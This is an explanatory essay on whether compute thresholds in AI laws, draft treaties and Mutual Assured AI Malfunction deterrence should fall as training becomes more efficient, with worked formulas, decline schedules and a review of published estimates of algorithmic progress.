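# Should Compute Thresholds Between States Fall as AI Training Becomes More Efficient?

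## What is a compute threshold, and how would states use one to deter each other?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, named in a law, treaty or threat, above which training an artificial intelligence (AI) model has consequences for whoever trains it. In the European Union, developers that cross the threshold take on duties towards the regulator. Several draft treaties would prohibit training above it. Some strategists expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project once it looks like a threat to their own survival. By announcing a threshold, a state might let its rival know in advance how much computation it can use before risking sabotage.

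Developers keep learning to get the same ability out of less computation, so they can eventually reach the ability that a fixed compute threshold once marked while staying below the threshold. Whether states should lower the threshold in response, and whether their threats would still deter each other if they did, depends a good deal on what exactly the threshold counts and what happens to a state that exceeds it.

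### Counting operations

Today's AI models consist of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust little by little during training to fit a mass of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one operation is, for example, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a movable decimal point. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) compare compute to the distance a car has covered and chip performance to how fast the car goes.

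Getting from hardware to FLOP takes one multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Computing capacity is usually measured against Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 990 trillion half-precision (16-bit) operations per second at its peak. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one such chip. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. For example, 10,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 40% of peak would perform 10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10^6), or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that a single Nvidia A100, an older chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. One A100 would need about 160,000 weeks at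 that speed to match the 90-day run.

The same formula can show how long a given set of chips would need to reach a threshold, and the result depends heavily on the share of peak speed the chips achieve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with FLOP limits. Its paper explaining those limits, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, says that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The chips would have to run at full peak speed to finish in that time, and at 40% of peak speed they would need five years.

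There is less agreement about which operations to count. Developers first pre-train a model on broad data, which takes a long time and a lot of compute, and then improve it with methods that use less, such as fine-tuning on particular tasks. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts all of this, including the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%. The most they knew of it adding was 14%, excluding a small robotics model. MIRI sets a separate, lower limit for post-training. The choice of method hardly matters for a reporting duty, but it could matter for a threat of force, since the same project might be over the threshold by one method and under it by another.

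### Why count operations at all?

Governments want to limit dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or doing the work of AI researchers. A compute threshold stands for a fixed level of dangerous ability, called its reference capability. MIRI objects to writing that ability into the rule in place of a FLOP limit, because nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then a dangerous one may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler point out that a company that rents out chips can verify how much computation a customer used without learning the customer's trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also affects only rich developers.

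The link between compute and ability comes from scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. More compute lowers a model's loss, roughly its error in predicting text it has not seen, and models with lower loss tend to do better at other things. MIRI acknowledges that a loss value means nothing until someone ties it to a real-world ability, which has proved hard, and that the laws hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same. Both are now improving fast. For these reasons, nobody can say how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, or even an automated AI researcher.

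The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting the model use more computing power to work out an answer. Two models with equal training compute can therefore differ considerably in ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such techniques can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they still preferred to count only pre-training compute, because the scaling laws describe only that stage. Their position was reasonable in 2024 but is harder to defend now that more of the improvement comes after pre-training.

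They conclude only that compute should serve as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold is a reason to examine a model more closely, and its developer's obligations should depend on what that examination finds. Both international uses attach more severe consequences to crossing the threshold, and the difficulty is deciding how far a filter can justify them.

### From paperwork to prohibition

The domestic thresholds in Europe and the United States fit the filter idea well. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, report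 how they secured the model's parameters, and share the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A Californian bill, SB 1047, used the same threshold and also required that the compute cost more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. If a threshold of this kind is wrong, the developer of a harmless model has to do some extra paperwork, or a risky model escapes scrutiny for a while.

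A treaty ban is a much more demanding use of the same threshold. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted an early version, a worldwide moratorium modeled partly on the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. The most detailed text so far is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. To make compliance verifiable, the agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Existing models could stay in use.

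The prohibited zone begins at less compute than it took to train some models that anyone could download in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. MIRI did not consider these models dangerous in the relevant sense. It chose a low number because it does not know how much compute is dangerous, and it describes even 10^24 as a gamble that this much compute, with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins, will not be enough to create superintelligence.

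The published figures span four orders of magnitude. On the cluster from the worked example, 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of peak, they correspond to very different lengths of time:

| Threshold | Where it appears | What crossing it brings | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty | Approval and monitoring | 42 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty, post-training only | Prohibition | 7 hours |
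| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty | Prohibition | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | US executive order (revoked) | Notification and reporting | 292 days |

Treaty drafters generally expect to revise their compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues allow for changes after the agreement takes effect, and the essay Keep the Future Human would let an international agency lower its limit when algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues also back their ban with threats against states that will not comply, starting with sanctions and visa bans and ending with the disruption of their AI projects. Those threats enforce rules that the parties have negotiated, with inspectors to establish the facts, but deterrence can work without negotiated rules or inspectors.

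### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state sets a deterrence threshold by warning a rival that it will respond with sabotage or force if the rival trains a model using more than a set amount of compute. The rival need not have agreed to this limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the best-known version of this threat, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

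The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts from how superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would change the balance of power. A state that had it alone might develop weapons that overwhelm every rival, and might even escape the restraint of nuclear deterrence. Or it might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone else just as much. According to the argument, other powers will foresee these dangers and act before they arise. MAIM is thus partly a forecast of how states will behave and partly advice on how to make that behaviour less dangerous.

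States would threaten only bids for dominance, meaning projects that a rival perceives as an imminent danger to its survival. They would begin with espionage, then move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that such attacks would work for now because frontier development needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. They add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

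The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can answer an attack with an annihilating one. MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate afterwards, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to the American effort against Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore argue that the victim need not know who did the damage, because the prospect of losing the project is enough to deter. They do not expect MAIM to last forever, but want it to buy some years in which states can build something more stable and easier to verify. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, also expects a slowdown rather than a permanent halt, because some advances do not depend on big clusters in known places.

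*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, does not specify how many FLOP would trigger a response. It mentions FLOP only in a remark about scaling laws, and it lists defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems" that remain. Hendrycks and Khoja give no figure in their reply to critics either. The line they do name is an "intelligence recursion", by which they mean fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to today's AI-assisted research. They think disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state is designing the next generation without human direction.

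Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines in advance. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. But Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat against "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with many definitions) would be too vague to guide anyone, and they rely on continuing talks between states to make the lines clearer.

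A deterrence threshold in FLOP is therefore an addition to MAIM, and not a very natural one, because recursion is an activity and the threshold measures the size of a training run. AI systems that do research would use much of their compute to run copies of themselves and to run experiments, possibly without any single training run above the threshold. A training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP may also have nothing to do with recursion.

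A compute threshold could still have a role. David Abecassis, who helped lead the writing of MIRI's draft treaty, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections run to months or years, and that if these prove wrong, better transparency could support earlier redlines with wider safety margins. A compute limit is an obvious candidate for such a redline, because a state can declare it, and check a planned run's estimated compute against it, before training begins. But a wrong number would do far more harm than under the AI Act, because a limit set too low might lead a state to attack a data centre that threatened nobody, while the dangerous project would never cross one set too high.

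### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

Even a threshold that was right when it was set would become outdated because of algorithmic progress, which means improvements in methods and data that reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. Falling chip prices also make AI cheaper, but they affect a compute threshold quite differently. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation one dollar buys on machine learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years.

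A model that takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train uses twice the compute that MIRI's limit allows. If the price of computation halves, the training run costs half as much and more people can afford it, but it still takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and remains illegal. If a better algorithm instead cuts the compute needed to slightly less than half, the cost falls by about the same amount, and developers can train an equally capable model without exceeding the limit.

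The growth of the largest training runs is a separate trend. Heim and Koessler estimate that their compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Developers have used both better algorithms and bigger clusters to make models more capable, so the largest run keeps growing even as the compute needed to match an older model shrinks. Based on published estimates, MIRI puts that shrinkage at about threefold a year, and suspects that it is faster. It imagines its agreement taking effect one or two years after the proposal, by which time a model trained with exactly 10^24 FLOP could be much more capable than any its drafters had seen trained with that much compute.

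## Why would the threshold have to fall, and what would a schedule look like?

A fixed threshold becomes looser every year because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a given model. To keep forbidding the same dangerous model, states have to lower the threshold at the same rate. If the compute needed falls tenfold in a year, the threshold must also fall tenfold.

### Where the idea comes from

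In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs in a TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Governments would cap training compute and lower the cap over the years "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". Yudkowsky gave neither a starting number nor a rate of decline. He wanted no exceptions, even for militaries, and wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

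Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, from later the same year, would ban systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulate those above 10^21. Its signatories would acknowledge that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, because of better algorithms and discoveries such as new ways of prompting a finished model. They would meet at least once a year to review the ban, but the draft has no formula for how far to lower the threshold. Other drafters have mostly left the size of the revisions open too. According to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), treaty proposals generally start from lower thresholds than national laws.

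Barnett, who works at MIRI, makes the most recent version of the argument in *The Closing Window* (2026), which separates two effects of more efficient training. First, on large clusters that inspectors already watch, states must lower the threshold once a dangerous model can be trained with less compute than the threshold. Second, clusters too small for anyone to watch gradually become able to train such a model, and lowering the threshold does nothing about them. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters or, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests, monitor a large amount of compute from the beginning. Barnett thinks that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

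### Deriving the schedule

The annual reduction factor, r, is the number of times less compute a given capability needs after one year. At r = 3, a capability that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP today takes 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after. A declining schedule lowers the threshold by the same factor. If the threshold starts at T0, it is T0/r after one year and T0/r² after two, and in general, after t years:

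T(t) = T0 / r^t

The threshold can fall daily, because t doesn't have to be a whole number. At r = 10, it would fall by about 0.63% a day.

The same formula gives the date at which the threshold reaches some lower level F, such as the largest run that a university can afford. Setting T0 / r^t equal to F gives r^t = T0/F, and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

t = ln(T0/F) / ln r

The time depends only on the ratio between the two levels, so each further factor of ten takes one year at r = 10 and about 2.1 years at r = 3.

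Published estimates of r vary widely, and Barnett cites a range from 3 to 60. The low end comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language models released up to 2023, and two other estimates that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists are close to it, at about 3 and 4. A value of 10 is possible according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*; Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The high end comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Starting from an illustrative 10^26 FLOP, and with 6 as an intermediate value, the schedule gives:

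| r | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to fall to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^23 | 10^21 | 2 years |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^17 | 1.1 years |

The highest and lowest thresholds in the table differ by a factor of 20 after one year and about 3 million after five years. Small disagreements about r therefore matter much more for a treaty meant to last than for next year's threshold.

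The last figure in the bottom row, 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP, can't be right. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would perform that many operations in about five and a half minutes. By a common approximation, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (roughly a word or part of a word) in the training data, so this is enough to train a model with 10 million parameters on about 2 billion tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has roughly 12,000 times as many parameters. It is very hard to believe that a model so small could hold the knowledge needed to help make a pathogen, let alone replace AI researchers, however good the algorithm.

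So efficiency progress has to slow down well before the fifth year. MIRI fitted its rate only to models from 2023 to 2025, and included improvements made after the initial training. Over such a short period, developers may have been making gains that they can make only once. Epoch AI suspects that most of this progress comes from better data, and developers presumably can't keep replacing bad data with good indefinitely. A rate of 60 may still be worth worrying about over the next year. Using the table's method, that rate would give a threshold of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

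A schedule can allow for this by using a different r each year and dividing the starting threshold by each in turn. With rates of 60, 10 and 3 in successive years, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 5.6 × 10^22 after three years, about 120 times higher than if the rate stayed at 60. But somebody then has to forecast the slowdown as well as the rate.

### The cost of reviewing once a year

Treaty drafters tend to prefer periodic reviews to a formula, which leaves the threshold fixed between reviews. Suppose that r = 10 and that the parties set the threshold at exactly the right level, with no margin, at their annual meeting on 1 January. It will be slightly too high by 2 January, and by 31 December it will be ten times too high, because the reference capability will need only a tenth as much compute.

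The parties could instead pick the number that will be right on the last day. The threshold would then start ten times too low, forbidding runs with only a tenth of the compute that a dangerous model needs at that point. With D years between reviews, the gap is a factor of r^D, and the parties can only choose whether it lies above the right level, below it, or partly on each side. Meeting every three months would shrink the gap to a factor of 1.8 at r = 10 and 2.8 at r = 60.

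Long training runs cause a related problem. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, frontier training typically lasts several months. If r = 10, a three-month run whose total compute is just under the threshold when it starts would be at 1.8 times the threshold when it finishes. The rule would therefore have to specify which date counts. If it is the start date, a developer could begin a run early and prolong it under an old limit. If it is the end date, developers need to know the future schedule before they start.

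A threshold that falls continuously at the correct rate keeps pace with the compute requirement between reviews, but the parties may have the rate wrong. If they lower the threshold threefold a year while the compute requirement actually falls tenfold, it will be 3.3 times too high after one year, 37 times after three and about 410 times after five. An error this large is plausible, given that Epoch AI thinks relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to an order of magnitude. Reviews can correct the error, but reviewers have to work from models that developers have already trained and disclosed. If their data is a year old and the next review is a year away, the error builds up for two years and the threshold ends up 11 times too high.

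Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress at r = 3. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about the average trend, because states would have plenty of warning if a steady threefold yearly decline were making the agreement unstable, but might have very little if a new architecture did so.

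Putting these together gives a rough formula for how far below the best estimate a threshold should start:

margin = (r_max / r_s)^D × J

Here r_max is the fastest decline the parties want to guard against, r_s is the rate at which the threshold slides between reviews, D is the number of years from the last reliable measurement to the next review, and J is the size of the largest jump they want to withstand. If the threshold stays fixed between reviews, r_s = 1.

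With annual reviews, up-to-date measurements, r_max = 10 and J = 7.2, a fixed threshold needs a margin of 72. If the threshold slides down at r = 3 between reviews, a margin of 24 is enough. If the measurements are also a year old, the margin rises to 80. More frequent reviews help only up to a point, because a fixed threshold with quarterly reviews still needs a margin of about 13, mostly to cover the jump. These numbers are probably a bit too cautious, since long-run estimates of r already include the effect of the transformer. But they leave out the buffer of roughly an order of magnitude that Heim and Koessler suggest for future improvements in post-training, which would multiply the margin by another ten wherever both the threshold and r cover only pre-training.

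The margin also forbids harmless runs. With a 72-fold margin, a state that believes danger begins at 10^26 FLOP would have to ban, or threaten to stop, anything above 1.4 × 10^24. This is close to the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, although MIRI derived its limit differently.

### Starting very low

The parties can choose a threshold so low that it should stay safe for some time, rather than estimate where danger begins and lower the threshold as that point falls. Scher and colleagues did this when they chose 10^24 FLOP for their proposed ban. They expect AI trained with that much compute and current algorithms not to be dangerous, and they want "breathing room" and a buffer against further progress. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues point out that arms control treaties have also set limits below what states already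 had, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

MIRI would like the threshold to allow the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. Setting it too low would waste a great deal of value and setting it too high would be very dangerous, but nobody knows where the danger begins. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake. It also sees signs that the danger may be close. AI companies have begun to say that they can't rule out their models substantially helping novices to develop biological or chemical weapons, and anecdotal evidence suggests that AI is starting to speed up research inside the companies.

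A higher threshold would be easier to monitor, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000. MIRI gave ease of monitoring little weight. Much of the buffer is meant to cover the progress developers make in the one or two years before the agreement takes effect.

How long the buffer lasts depends on r and on the unknown starting point. If a capability needs C FLOP with mid-2025 methods, a run of 10^24 FLOP can reach it after ln(C/10^24) / ln r years:

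| Compute needed in mid-2025 | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 10 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP (gpt-oss-120B) | 18 months | 11 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

Suppose that in mid-2025 danger began at 10^26 FLOP, and that the treaty takes two years to come into force. At r = 3, a little over two years of buffer would remain when it does, and at r = 6, about seven months. At r = 10 the buffer would run out just as the treaty started, and at r = 60 it would have run out more than ten months earlier.

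Efficiency gains have already weakened the limit somewhat. Scher and colleagues compared their limit of 10^24 FLOP with the state of the art in August 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, was close to the frontier. Fourteen months later, if efficiency triples each year (r = 3), a run of 10^24 FLOP should achieve what took 3.6 × 10^24 then, so a developer who obeyed the limit could already train a model slightly better than DeepSeek-V3. At r = 10, the same run would achieve what took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in August 2025.

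The draft would also address this by restricting research that makes training more efficient. If that worked, r would fall towards 1 once the agreement took effect, and the buffer would only have to cover the time before then. Without such restrictions, a low starting threshold postpones the need for a declining schedule but doesn't remove it.

Monitoring would begin at the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP, which was chosen for different reasons. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster they would leave unmonitored, would take about a week to perform that many operations, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. Hobbyists therefore wouldn't cross the limit by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would see the training code and could test the finished models. This would help the treaty's technical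 body estimate how fast algorithms were still improving despite the research restrictions, and adjust the thresholds. Nobody would check training runs below 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI describes this limit as a gamble too, because illicit research might make 10^22 FLOP enough for superintelligence.

The limit on chips has the same weakness as the limits on operations. If the compute needed for some capability fell from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, 16 H100s could train a model with that capability in 73 days instead of two years. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the same FLOP limits, discusses this in a note. Sixteen chips is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe, but the drafters consider it likely to be safe "for some time yet" and expect the limit to change later.

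### What the formula takes for granted

An error in a schedule's starting point persists even if states know r perfectly. If a dangerous model really takes 10^24 FLOP and states start at 10^26, their threshold will be 100 times too high in every later year. It will reach each level 4.2 years late at r = 3, or two years late at r = 10. MIRI admits that nobody knows the right number, and this uncertainty is as much of a problem for a declining schedule as for a fixed limit. A precise r could easily make the whole threshold seem more precise than it is.

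The formula also assumes that r holds steady, but a compute cap might change it. In experiments for MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most innovations gave small gains that were the same at every scale. Together they improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten, which was under 10% of the total improvement the researchers extrapolated to 2025. Most of the total came from innovations that save more in larger training runs. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, this implies that apparent progress would have been much smaller if training runs had not grown. If this is correct, a treaty that stopped runs from growing would also slow the efficiency gains that the schedule is meant to track. A schedule based on the historical r would then fall too fast and forbid more and more harmless training.

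Other developments would push r up. Much algorithmic progress comes from ordinary research and engineering, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as work that AI may automate relatively early. Developers can use a better algorithm in their next training run. They can also save compute by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways to obtain comparable capabilities while staying below a threshold. It also cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Her objection also applies to a declining schedule if the rate is fixed in advance, because the schedule is then hard-coded too.

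Finally, a single schedule assumes the same r for every dangerous capability. Evidence from image recognition casts doubt on this. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates how long it took to halve the compute needed for different levels of accuracy. For models that label 60% of images correctly on the first guess, the halving time was 7.7 months, equivalent to r = 2.9. At 80% it was 6.7 months (r = 3.5), and at 84% it was 5.4 months (r = 4.7). At 88%, close to the best results of the time, it was 0.67 months, which would mean an r of about 250,000. That last value shouldn't be taken literally, and the paper presents these figures to show how sensitive such estimates are to the accuracy level chosen. But a treaty's reference capability would probably also be close to the best that existing models can do, where the estimates are least reliable.

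Different kinds of model may also need different thresholds from the start. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general one. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for specialised biological tools, which generally take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models and depend much more on the quality of their data.

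When several capabilities are dangerous, the threshold has to follow whichever needs the least training compute at the time. Suppose that training a model that can help a novice make a pathogen takes 10^26 FLOP today, while training one that can automate AI research takes 10^27, and that the first requirement falls threefold a year and the second tenfold. The pathogen capability determines the threshold for about 23 months. After that, automating AI research needs less compute, so the threshold has to fall tenfold a year instead of threefold. A state that had measured only the pathogen capability would have no reason to expect the change, and after three years its threshold would be almost four times too high.

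## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

The most direct way to measure the annual reduction factor, r, would be to train one model with old methods and another with new ones until they reach the same level of ability, then compare the FLOP used. This would be far too expensive for the largest models, so researchers mostly estimate r from models that developers have already released. For each model, they need the training compute, a measure of ability and the release date. Epoch AI points out that developers often keep training compute secret, and that benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) rarely stay useful long enough to measure ability over many years.

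### The long-run baseline

The most familiar figure, a threefold fall each year, comes from the study of language models by Ho and colleagues (2024). They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured ability by how well each one predicts text. They started from a scaling law that relates a model's loss to its number of parameters, N, and its amount of training data, D, and let both grow in effect over time:

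loss = E + A / (N·e^(gt))^α + B / (D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is time in years, and the other letters stand for constants fitted to the data. The factor e^(gt) treats a newer model as if it were larger than it really is, because its design makes better use of each parameter, and e^(ht) does the same for data. A developer can therefore cut N by a factor of e^g and D by a factor of e^h each year and still get the same loss. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, it falls each year by a factor of:

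r = e^(g + h)

In the fitted model, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, so r = 2.7. The 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to an r between 1.8 and 6.3. Using updated data, Epoch AI gives a much wider interval for r for the same study, from 1.5 to 64.

The rate is similar for image recognition. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, so r = 2.5 (95% interval 1.4 to 8). The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies, because Erdil and Besiroglu also worked on the language study and modelled progress in much the same way.

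Models like these can assume that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which Epoch AI calls clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the results in either direction, and that in one case the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the published rate.

Prices offer a rough check from outside this line of work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tracks the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that this adjusted cost fell 3.2-fold per year for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

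That number is close to the other two, but it tracks the price of using a model, which depends on the compute needed to run it. A compute threshold counts the compute needed to train it. Developers can reduce running compute by training a small model for much longer than usual. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold reduction achieved this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Prices could therefore fall quickly while the training compute behind each model stayed the same or rose.

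### Estimates from benchmark scores

Since 2023 developers have made much of their progress after pre-training, and a measure of text prediction misses most of it. Benchmarks capture more, but the best models soon get nearly everything right on any one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and used 1,324 scores from 179 models. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the expected score depends on the difference between them:

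score = σ(a(C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, fitting all the scores together places an early model and a recent one on the same scale even if no benchmark was run on both.

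To get from capability to r, Ho and colleagues assume that capability grows with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same C with a value of ln F that is lower by Δb/k, so:

r = e^(Δb/k)

The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same recipe at several sizes, so differences in ability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives r = e^(0.297/0.168) = e^1.77, or about 6.

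But k sits in the denominator of an exponent and rests on only 12 models. It was 0.20 for the second Llama generation and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Changing k from one to the other, with Δb left at 0.297, moves r from 4.4 to 12. With the uncertainty in Δb added, the estimates range from 1 to 50. Other reasonable choices also matter:

| Choice | r |
|---|---|
| Main method | 6 |
| Include distilled models | 5 |
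| Estimate k from all models with known compute | 2.7 |
| Follow the most efficient models instead of the most capable | 9 |
| Fit compute and release date in a single regression | 20 |

The low figure of 2.7 is probably biased downward. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting a line through all of them attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. The regression has a related problem, since compute and algorithms have improved together and their effects are hard to separate in the data.

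Ho and colleagues also made estimates without the formula, by looking for models that reached the same narrow band of capability with less and less compute. The result varied from 2 to 400 depending on the band, with a median of about 10. They considered this method less reliable and put it in an appendix. The highest of the well-known estimates comes from almost the same method.

### Where the figure of 60 comes from

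MIRI's estimate is the work of Aaron Scher, the first author of its draft treaty. Scher set out to measure catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some earlier model has already shown. He took compute figures from Epoch AI's database and ability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over ten benchmarks. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a score, such as 35, and list the models that reach it in order of release.
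2. Keep the first model, and after that only models that used less training compute than every earlier one on the list.
3. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a straight line, whose slope gives r for that score.
4. Repeat this for scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on, and combine the slopes.

Some of the lines rest on very little:

| Score | Models on the line | Period | r |
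|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26 |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17 |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1 |

Scher averaged the slopes on a logarithmic scale, using subjective weights and excluding scores of 50 or more, and got 57, which he rounded to 60. The median slope is 16. The difference comes largely from the line for a score of 45, without which the same weighted average would be about 25. That line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less compute, a drop too large to attribute to a week of algorithmic progress.

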